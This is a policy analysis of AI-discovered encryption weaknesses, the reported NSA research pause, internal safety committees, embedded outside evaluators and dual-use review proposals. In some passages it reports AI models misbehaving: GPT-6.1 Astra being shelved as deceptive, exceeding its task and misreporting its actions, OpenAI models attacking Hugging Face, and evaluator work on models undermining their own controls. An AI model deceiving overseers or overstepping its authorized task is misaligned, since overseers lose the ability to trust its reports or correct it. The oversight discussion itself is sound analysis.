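On November 30, during its reported pause, Anthropic published papers on the mathematics behind the newest encryption standards. These "post-quantum" standards are supposed to withstand future quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the papers describe theoretical weaknesses in two of the new methods, but that these are not serious enough to stop using them. Anthropic may have finished the work before October, or the pause may not have covered it.

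The public warning came two days later and concerned different, unpublished findings. The NSA (2026) told operators of the government's most sensitive systems to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting encryption in use and that these, along with quantum computing, posed "a significant threat". In a joint statement that day with two other government offices, the NSA said recent AI advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". These statements are compatible because replacing encryption takes years, and an attack that takes too much computing power today may become practical before the replacement is finished.

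Eight technology companies backed the government's call that night. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, as saying that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

Nobody said which encryption was affected. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, had received a briefing. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post in which Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, advised people to assume the worst about RSA and elliptic curves, the two methods behind most web security. Other experts tried to work out the answer from the NSA's guidance, which told operators to remove several methods, including some that websites commonly use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Bruce Schneier, a well-known cryptographer, said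 a reliable source had told him that a common elliptic curve was "broken". He noted that cryptographers use the word differently from most people. They may call a method broken when an attack is faster than it should be, even if nobody could carry it out in practice.

The price of bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, fell sharply. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), the security expert Christopher Soghoian warned that panic could lead organizations to replace their encryption too quickly and knock important systems offline.

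In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the internet's encryption while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not mention a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

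### What people have confirmed by name

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| AI companies found weaknesses in encryption now in use | Anthropic, OpenAI and three US government offices |
| The two companies restricted access to their findings | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| The government asked for a pause | Unnamed sources, in the New York Times and Reuters; Axios, without describing its sources |
| Google paused in November, and the NSA has drafted rules | Two unnamed sources, in Reuters |
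| Anthropic paused in October | One unnamed source, in Reuters |
| The companies could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power | Axios, without describing its sources |

The reports agree that the government made a request but differ on whether all the companies complied. VandeHei, writing for Axios, could not tell, while Reuters's sources said all three had. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to Reuters. Constantin (2026) writes in *NSA weighs security clearances for AI cryptography work, Reuters reports* that The Information was the first to report OpenAI's pause and the New York Times later linked it to the NSA.

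OpenAI's Sam Altman came closest to confirming the government's role. On a podcast broadcast on December 6, he called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government had correctly taken it upon itself to decide how such work happens and "who sees what when". The companies' joint statement also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies would have had little reason to mention this unless someone wanted to slow the research, and Johnson read the passage as a protest against restrictions.

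Nobody has published the terms of the code-breaking pause, so outsiders do not know what work it covers or what would end it. By contrast, the scientists behind the H5N1 moratorium announced it publicly and said it would initially last 60 days.

It is also unclear how voluntary the pause was. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, and Anthropic was still fighting the department's supply-chain designation in court when it reportedly stopped this research in October. No public evidence connects the dispute to the pause, but the dispute gave Anthropic good reason to agree to the NSA's request.

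### The rules under discussion

The NSA has shown the companies a three-part set of proposed rules that would outlast a temporary pause, according to the Reuters report in Geo News. Reuters could not establish whether the government would make the rules binding, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them.

People in the AI industry would need a US security clearance for sensitive cryptography work. The government often requires clearances from contractors who handle its secrets, but has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. A clearance brings a lasting duty of secrecy, so researchers who accepted one could lose the freedom to discuss their own results. Reuters judged that the requirement would be the strictest American limit on cryptographic technology since the 1990s.

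The NSA would get a first look at any significant findings. This resembles the advance copies that Anthropic provided in July, except that it would be required. The company could still publish a finding if the agency only had to receive it before others did, but the agency could block publication if it had the power to classify the finding. Reuters does not report which arrangement the NSA intends.

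The third part would limit commercial users' use of AI to search for weaknesses in encryption. People without specialist training supervised the HAWK attack, so controlling only the companies' own researchers would leave an obvious gap. Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised more safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. But the people who design encryption test it by attacking it, so a filter that blocks all such requests would hinder them too, unless the companies exempted vetted researchers, as they do in the staged release of hacking models.

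None of these rules would reach someone abroad who runs an open-weight model on their own computers.

### Unreleased models the government turned back

The NSA's role in AI may extend beyond code-breaking. VandeHei reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down, and that the Trump administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to a secret regulatory regime.

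He does not name the models, say when this happened or explain what the government objected to. "Rejected" could mean that a company could not release a model at all or that it had to change the model first. He may be counting the export controls on Anthropic's models and the request to limit GPT-5.6, both from June, although Anthropic's models were already on sale.

Earlier reports make a large role for the NSA plausible. In August, its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The agency was playing a key part in the government's new voluntary testing program, but the deputy director did not say which companies had joined. The same month, the Defense One article *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described secret safety measures that the White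 House was developing with companies. Lawmakers called the administration's approach "ad-hoc".

There are practical reasons to use the NSA. VandeHei considers it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the strongest models and handle a sudden encryption crisis. A company may also be more willing to show an unfinished model to an agency used to keeping secrets.

Because the NSA's reviews are secret, outsiders cannot judge the results. There is no public list of the criteria or cases, whereas the health department's panel on dangerous pathogens, though also secretive, had published criteria, and auditors could count its cases. A company whose model the government turns back cannot compare its treatment with a competitor's, and customers cannot tell whether a model is late because it is dangerous or because it would expose a method the NSA uses.

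### How much time a pause can buy

The main argument for a pause is that the world needs time to replace its encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to new encryption in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. Most organizations have less money and fewer experts. Some hardware has encryption built in, so its owners may have to buy new devices.

This is a strong argument for keeping a working attack secret, but a weaker one for not looking for it, because a company could find a flaw, tell the people who need to fix it and keep the details secret. The case for stopping the search also depends on the risk that the company might fail to keep the secret, since nobody can steal an attack that has not been found. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials feared that China could steal the research. That fear is reasonable. Outsiders got into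 Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, and OpenAI took a week to learn that its own models had attacked another company.

A delay also helps protect old messages. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read when they have the means. New encryption will not protect what they have already copied, but many secrets lose their value with time, so fewer of those messages will still matter if an attack arrives five years later.

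How long a pause helps depends on how soon someone else makes the same discoveries. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign AI companies would freely do the research Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar point in their joint statement, noting that American labs "are not the only research labs". Their own experience supports this. The two competitors found weaknesses separately within months, though neither has said whether they found the same ones. The need for computing power may slow others down. If an attack needs as much as Axios suggests, fewer groups could carry it out, even if many could work out the theory.

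One of Reuters's sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The 90 days refer to the models' general ability, which the companies kept improving during the pause, so the pause did not use up two-thirds of the American lead. But the figures suggest that by the end of a year-long pause, foreign researchers would probably have models good enough to do the paused work, while the Americans who might have warned of the results would still be waiting for permission.

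### Who would lose by it

US clearances are generally open only to citizens, but American AI companies employ experts from many countries. Under the proposed rules, companies would have to seek exemptions or restrict important research to their American staff. One of Reuters's sources said the government could classify some foreign cryptographers' own work and then forbid them to read it, much as the secrecy order of 1978 silenced Davida. Some might leave for a company in another country, which would weaken the American lead the rules are meant to protect.

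Defenders would lose knowledge as well. An organization with thousands of systems cannot decide well what to replace first if it doesn't know which encryption methods are weak or how weak they are. On December 3, NIST (2026), the civilian agency that sets US encryption standards, told organizations to start with their most critical systems, but it did not name any weak methods. Soghoian points out that its statement did not appear to address the unpublished findings. He also understands that the experts who know the details had to promise secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they speak. Academic cryptographers have therefore had little part in the public discussion that Anthropic called for in July.

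The post-quantum methods need testing too. They have had fewer years of scrutiny than the methods they replace, and some candidates have already failed. Researchers broke SIKE in about an hour on a laptop, and an AI model found the weakness in HAWK before anyone had adopted it. If the pause covers such tests, the government is telling everyone to move quickly to new encryption while asking companies not to use some of the best tools for checking it. One of Reuters's sources described the leading American companies as being at a virtual standstill, which suggests that the pause is broad. A pause limited to attacks on encryption already in use would keep much of the benefit and hinder defenders less.

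Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that industry leaders and independent experts have argued that research controls would harm national security. The companies have a commercial interest in fewer rules, but independent experts like Soghoian do not.

### Guarding codes and breaking them

A flaw in common encryption helps the NSA spy on other countries only while the flaw stays secret, but to protect American systems, the agency has to let people learn about the flaw and fix it.

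The NSA has served both purposes at once before. In the 1970s it advised IBM on the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher for government and commercial use. IBM protected the design against a powerful method of attack and, at the NSA's request, kept that method secret until academics discovered it around 1990. But the NSA persuaded IBM that a shorter key would be enough. In 1998 a civil liberties group spent less than $250,000 to build a machine that could find such a key in days.

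Nobody without access to classified information knows whether the NSA had already found the weaknesses that the AI companies reported. Soghoian argues that if it had, and kept them secret in order to use them, disclosure would have let organizations start earlier and avoid a rushed and expensive replacement. He has no evidence that it did. In 2014 Bloomberg reported, citing two anonymous sources, that the NSA had known about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, for at least two years and had used it. The agency denied this.

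The government has a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to disclose flaws it discovers. Soghoian thinks it favors secrecy and probably does not apply to attacks on the mathematics of encryption. If he is right, the NSA could receive a company's finding under a first-look rule without having to consult anyone outside the intelligence agencies about whether to disclose it.

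The events of December count in the NSA's favor. According to VandeHei, the agency warned the public sooner than even the companies expected. The warning urged American organizations to abandon weak encryption, and foreign governments that the NSA spies on could read it too. An agency that cared only about breaking codes would have kept quiet. But the NSA may have judged that others would soon find the same weaknesses, so it would gain little by keeping them secret. By that reasoning, it might not warn the public about a flaw that it expected nobody else to find for years.

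The NSA could continue the research even if the companies paused. The agency reportedly had access to Mythos Preview in April, and it employs many mathematicians. If it continued while the companies stopped, it would learn of new weaknesses before the people whose systems depend on the encryption, and the companies would be less likely to find the same flaws and press for disclosure. None of the reports mentions a deadline for the NSA to tell NIST or the makers of affected software what it had learned.

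## Review boards, outside assessors and auditors at AI companies

AI companies have their own safety committees, and in 2026 some began letting outside researchers work on their premises. The NSA also reviews unreleased AI models in secret. Universities have had local committees for risky biology research for about fifty years.

### Biosafety committees

In 1974, soon after biologists learned to move genes from one organism to another, a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues to postpone some of these experiments until they understood the risks. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide how the work could resume. The organizers kept biological weapons off the agenda. The participants agreed to match the precautions to the danger, so that an experiment with a harmless microbe would need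 little more than ordinary care, a riskier one would need a sealed laboratory, and a few experiments would have to wait.

NIH turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976 and told the institutions it funded to set up committees to apply them. Under the current guidelines, an institutional biosafety committee has at least five members, including at least two who represent the surrounding community and have no other connection with the institution. The institution chooses all the members, including the outsiders. For riskier experiments, a researcher describes the plan to the committee and cannot begin until the committee has checked the precautions against the guidelines and approved the work. The committees required by the 2026 gain-of-function policy are similar but need not include local people.

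A company without NIH money can ignore the guidelines unless a local law applies them. Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed such a law in 1977, after its city council halted some gene-transfer experiments and asked a board of residents to study the risks. The law covers companies as well as universities, and Cambridge still became one of the world's main centers of biotechnology.

There is little evidence on how well the committees work, and much of it is unflattering. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a watchdog group, asked hundreds of institutions for their committees' minutes. Many sent nothing useful, and some committees had rarely or never met. In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in a laboratory. The university did not tell the CDC until 2007, after the Sunshine Project had asked for its records. The CDC then suspended the university's work with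 dangerous agents, and the university later paid a $1 million penalty.

Nobody knows how many accidents the committees have prevented, because a researcher who switches to a safer method on a committee's advice leaves little record of it. The public can now see more of the committees' work, since NIH has required institutions to post the minutes online since June 2025.

### Safety committees inside the companies

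OpenAI has two levels of internal review. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, examines test results and safeguards and advises the company's leaders on whether to release a model. The Safety and Security Committee, made up of members of the OpenAI Foundation's board, oversees this process. Under commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, the committee can halt a release. The members OpenAI announced in 2024 included Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA.

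At Anthropic, much of the responsibility falls on one executive, the responsible scaling officer. Under the 2025 version of the company's safety policy, this officer and the chief executive decide together whether a model's safeguards are good enough, and then inform the board. A trust whose members own no shares in Anthropic can choose a majority of the board. Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, joined the trust in June 2025.

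Google DeepMind's own executives lead its Responsibility and Safety Council and its AGI Safety Council. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.) Under the company's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a set level of danger should not go on general release until the appropriate governance body accepts the argument that it is safe. The framework lists several possible bodies but does not specify which one makes the final decision.

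Unlike a university, none of the three companies has to include members of the public on its review board. OpenAI's committee comes closest, because most of its members do not work for the company.

A committee's formal power may also fail under pressure. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and the board reinstated him within five days of the dismissal. Google announced an outside advisory council on AI ethics in March 2019 and dissolved it about a week later, after employees objected to one of its members.

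### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in October 2026, but confirmed on September 28 that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was highly deceptive and willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). It did worse than its predecessor on two tests of whether it stayed within its authorized task and how it reported its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

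The decision disrupted OpenAI's plans to use the model in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool. It also shows which risks the company's reviewers will accept. Earlier that month OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, although it had rated the model "Critical" for its hacking ability. Filters and checks on customers can limit who uses such an ability, but they help less with a model that misreports what it has done, because the company relies partly on those reports to catch other problems.

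It is unclear who made the decision. Jain explained it publicly, but OpenAI has not said what part the Safety and Security Committee played, if any. The public first heard about it from the Wall Street Journal.

It is also unclear whether the decision covered defense customers. An army has at least as much reason as a software company to avoid a model that goes beyond its instructions and then gives a misleading account of what it did.

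### METR at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, was reviewing Anthropic's safety claims well before it had staff in the company's offices. In May 2026 it published its opinion of an Anthropic report on the risk that the company's models could cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). METR agreed that the risk was very low but said the report did not prove it. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

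METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

The companies promised more outside evaluation after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and urged other companies to do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started work. The company is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit, and Accenture, a consulting firm.

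Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove information in categories set in advance, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

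A large assessment published in November shows how much this power to redact can matter. From August 12 to October 29, METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had before late 2025. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers move faster.

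METR could tell readers where the redactions affected its conclusions, but it could not show them the evidence. It said this left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

This resembles the NSABB's first advice on the bird flu papers, which was to publish the conclusions and share the details only with people who needed them. Anthropic could do this because it controlled METR's access to the evidence. But the scientists the NSABB had in mind would have used the details to prepare for a pandemic, while METR's main job was to tell the public whether to believe Anthropic, which is harder to do without publishing the evidence.

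METR's access still gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In a public report in August, Anthropic had estimated that the speedup from AI was less than twofold. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it acknowledged that the speedup might already exceed two. METR calculated that one of the figures in that version implied a speedup of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold. Anthropic could not stop METR from publishing that disagreement, although it could redact the evidence.

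METR began this work two months before Anthropic announced the embedded team, so that team may be able to see or publish more. Brinsa writes that, for the November assessment, METR studied records and interviewed staff but did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

### The four assessors at OpenAI

Altman made a promise similar to Amodei's in September. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations that would work inside the company. They have different tasks:

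- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or on later models, and whether anyone would notice, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR is looking for misbehavior that OpenAI's own tests may have missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.
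- Transluce is spending six weeks, from early December, on the quality of OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception.
- Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, writes that this looks much like contract work.

The access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant their requests for more access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this access is not comparable to an employee's. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale,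 pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. She said conversations with employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but under Apollo's terms it may not do so just because a finding is unfavorable. The terms also require Apollo to get OpenAI's formal confirmation before publishing something it learned in conversation with an employee, unless Apollo can establish the fact independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

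Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If this rule had applied in September, it could have prevented Transluce from publishing its results on GPT-6.1 Astra. It is unclear whether the rule covers a model that OpenAI supplies only to defense customers.

The assessors cannot stop a release themselves, but one of them, Transluce, will give its complete findings directly to the Safety and Security Committee, which can. This may be the most useful part of the arrangement, provided the committee acts on the findings.

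The assessors also start earlier than outside testers used to. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, and that tests of a finished model could not have caught it. The NSABB had the same trouble with the bird flu papers, which it received after the experiments were over. Early access also helps when a company has military customers, since assessors may find a fault before the company makes separate civilian and military versions.

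### Authority, independence and standards

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisors because it dislikes their questions. Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. The rules for financial auditors would probably prohibit some of these relationships.

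Gyges is right about authority. METR twice disagreed with Anthropic publicly in its reviews, which makes the charge that it is too close to the company harder to support. But those reviews depended on Anthropic's consent, and a company is most likely to withdraw consent when a reviewer has found something serious.

Even an assessor with more authority would have little to measure a company against. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not make standardized claims about risk that an auditor could verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A biosafety committee can compare a laboratory with written rules about doors, airflow and protective clothing. The rules may be imperfect, but two committees inspecting the same laboratory should reach similar conclusions. By contrast, METR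 and Anthropic read the same private report and disagreed about whether Anthropic had reached its warning threshold.

### What the accord and the state laws add

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that leading AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. On December 3, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The minimum standards for their internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so the companies will have to choose auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

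Of the seven companies that agreed in May to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, only Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are on that list.

State laws are binding, but they mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large frontier developers publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who warn about serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois passed the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

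These laws cover companies that take no public money, which the federal rules on risky biology mostly do not. They are weaker where the customer is the federal government. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, and it lets developers redact their published documents to protect national security. If the same model problem occurred in a hospital and on a classified network, California might receive a report only of the hospital incident.

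### The EU AI Act's military exclusion

The European Union's AI Act gives a regulator the power that American assessors lack. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine the companies that make them. But the act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private company.

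The word "exclusively" matters most for frontier models. A targeting program sold only to armies is outside the act. If a company sells one system to both armies and hospitals, the system must comply, although the act does not regulate the armies' use of it. If an army's system is later used for policing or disaster relief, the act applies to that use.

The EU AI Act's military exclusion covers AI systems, meaning finished products, but many of a frontier company's duties apply to the general-purpose model underneath. A company that sells a model in Europe therefore has to test it for serious risks even if armed forces also use it. A version tuned for military use and sold only to defense ministries would probably fall outside the act. A company could then face less civilian oversight the more it changed a model for military customers, even though a version that refuses fewer requests may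 need more oversight.

### Who sees the military versions

Review boards, outside assessors and auditors at AI companies differ most in whether they can stop a release and what they can publish. Public documents mostly don't cover how these powers apply to military use.

| Body | Who appoints it? | Can it say no? | Can it publish? | Does it see military-tuned versions? | Does it see classified use? |
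|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The OpenAI Foundation's board | Yes, it can halt a release | No public document says | No public document says | No public document says |
| Anthropic's responsible scaling officer | Anthropic | Yes, together with the chief executive | Anthropic publishes redacted risk reports | No public document says | No, Anthropic cannot see how the military uses its copies |
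| Google DeepMind's safety councils | Google | Possibly; the framework does not say who has the final word | No public document says | No public document says | No public document says |
| METR's team at Anthropic | METR employs the team; Anthropic grants access | No | Yes, apart from what Anthropic redacts | No public document says | No, for the same reason as Anthropic |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI chooses the organizations | No | Yes, with redactions; Transluce cannot report on internal-only models | No public document says | No public document says |
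| Auditors under the White House accord | The companies hire them | No public document says | No public document says | No public document says | No public document says |
| European Commission | EU governments and the European Parliament | Yes, it can restrict sales | Yes, within confidentiality rules | Not if the version is exclusively military | No |

Even if Anthropic gave METR the same access as its own employees, METR would learn nothing about how soldiers use Claude, because Anthropic cannot see the copies of Claude on classified networks. Anthropic could let METR test Claude Gov before delivery, which would show how often the model refuses requests but not what users later ask it to do.

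OpenAI could in principle give outside assessors more access, since it says its own cleared staff stay involved in its classified deployment. An assessor would need a security clearance and the Pentagon's agreement to join them. The assessor could then report to cleared officials or members of Congress, but could tell the public very little.

The NSA already has the clearances and technical skill, but it is part of the Defense Department, which is also the customer. By contrast, the CDC was independent of the Army when it stopped the work at Dugway.

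EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to have a proposal ready by December 15 on how governments could help embedded evaluators, including who would pay them and what they could see. Giving evaluators a legal right of access would address much of Gyges's criticism, but that right would also have to bind the Pentagon to cover classified use.

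## An AI project taken through a life-sciences review

Several researchers have proposed applying the life sciences' rules on dual-use research to AI, and Stanford University has tied some of its AI grants to a similar review since 2020. Most of this work deals with misuse, so it barely covers military customers that may lawfully want a dangerous capability.

### Proposals to carry the rules over

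In 2023, Grinbaum and Adomaitis rewrote the NSABB's seven categories for language models, and some fit better than others. They replaced experiments that make a germ more harmful with models that make cyberattacks more effective, which a reviewer could test. But their counterpart to making a population more susceptible to a germ was society's growing reliance on AI, which no single project causes. They also recommended running standard tests for deliberate abuse, having independent testers try to provoke harmful behavior, and publishing the results alongside the model.

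They acknowledged that their proposal had a serious weakness, because rules on dual-use research of concern (DURC) work mainly through public funding and leading AI developers hardly depend on it. They still saw political value in the DURC label, because it would show that governments understood how much influence these models have.

*Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) makes a narrower proposal, which covers models trained on biological data such as genetic sequences. Tests would measure what a model can do, whichever pathogen is involved, because a list of known pathogens leaves out any new one that a model helps design. The first tests would look for abilities that could help start a pandemic, such as designing a virus that spreads more easily. Before testing, governments and developers would agree on which results were unacceptable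 and what would follow from them, such as restricted access or a government review.

Under this plan, someone may have to build a virus to find out whether a model's design for it works, which creates the danger the test was supposed to prevent. Hacking is easier to test safely because a model can attack an unused copy of a network.

Some proposals from 2026 build on testing AI abilities. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) measures how well general language models use specialized protein design tools and suggests using the scores to set thresholds. The best models matched or beat human experts on reasoning and interpretation. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) suggests that research funders and institutions could require tests, access limits and activity logs for AI agents that use biological, chemical or hacking tools.

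*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes controlling the data instead. It sorts biological data into five levels. The lowest covers the great majority of data, which would stay open, and the highest covers data on changes that make pandemic viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease. Some evidence suggests this could work. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, and the model did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. It improved when other researchers trained it further on such viruses. Data controls would do less to limit a model's hacking ability, since Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's to its general skill with software.

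Bloomfield and colleagues also draw four lessons from earlier oversight of biology. The rules should leave little room for subjective judgment, and a neutral body should enforce them. Researchers should have guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal. Privately funded scientists should follow the same rules as everyone else.

### Stanford's review of AI grants

Researchers who want a grant from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI must explain how their project could harm society and what they will do about it. The institute chooses the proposals it wants to fund, and at least two members of a faculty panel then read each one. The institute releases no money until this Ethics and Society Review is complete, but it still makes the final funding decision.

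*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year, when the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. The panel asked all six large projects and ten of the seed projects (29%) to respond to its concerns, and it eventually supported every project. Panelists raised a problem that the researchers had not mentioned for 26 of the 35 seed projects, including 18 of the 25 that the panel approved without asking for a response.

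In a survey, 58% of the researchers who replied said the review had influenced their project's design. Some of the people who created the review also co-wrote the study, and a third of the seed projects did not answer the survey. In follow-up interviews, four of 16 researchers could name a specific change they had made, and six more expected the review to shape work that had barely begun. The review seems to have made researchers think of more risks, but it is less clear how often it made their projects safer.

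One seed project raised an issue similar to that of military customers. It planned to build AI that interprets images of the Earth for environmental purposes. The researchers noted that armies and intelligence agencies in authoritarian states could use it for mass surveillance, but argued that such states could already collect the data they needed. The panelists pointed out that naming a possible misuse does nothing to prevent it, but they let the project go ahead without asking the researchers to respond.

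By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024). One was for a model to predict whether new chemicals are toxic, the kind of model that an American company had repurposed to design nerve agents. The panel asked for stronger safeguards. The researchers consulted federal officials, industry leaders and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and returned to the panel for help. In response, it developed a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

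A funding condition works at Stanford because researchers there need the money. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* offers up to $75,000 for a year's work, which would not persuade a frontier company to change a model. All the research the panel had reviewed by late 2024 was worth about a third of the $200 million ceiling on one company's Pentagon contract.

### Defining the project

Suppose a company plans to train a stronger model for all its customers. A defense agency asks for a version that refuses fewer requests and is better at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company agrees to follow rules modeled on the 2026 policy for biology.

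The reviewers first have to decide whether either project is "of concern". Biology's rules offer little help with work done entirely on computers, which the 2026 policy mostly leaves out. The first question in NTI's *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks*, a screening guide for research funders, is whether a project is purely computational. If it is, the guide refers funders to other guidelines, because its own for computational work are still under development.

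The structure of the 2026 definition would carry over well, but the listed outcomes would have to change. One new outcome might be the ability to break into well-defended systems without human help, which is close to OpenAI's threshold for a "Critical" model.

That entry would cover the agency's request for better cyber skills, and the new model itself if it became good enough at hacking. It could miss the request for fewer refusals, because removing refusals lets users reach an ability the model already has and may not add a new one. The biological categories describe the germ rather than the safeguards that control access to it, so the list would need a separate entry for removing safeguards from a model that is already dangerous.

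The outright ban on dangerous research would not work here because armies can lawfully break into an enemy's networks in some circumstances, and the agency wants to buy this ability. Copying the biological ban would forbid the contract, while exempting every lawful use would leave reviewers with little to decide. They would instead have to judge whether the company and the agency can keep the ability from spreading and control what people do with it.

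### Self-declaration and the audit

The company could use a written declaration like the one biologists submit, but because many people work on a frontier model, the company would have to make one person responsible for each project. That person would need to fill in the form before training, when staff can only predict the model's capabilities, and again afterward, when they can test them.

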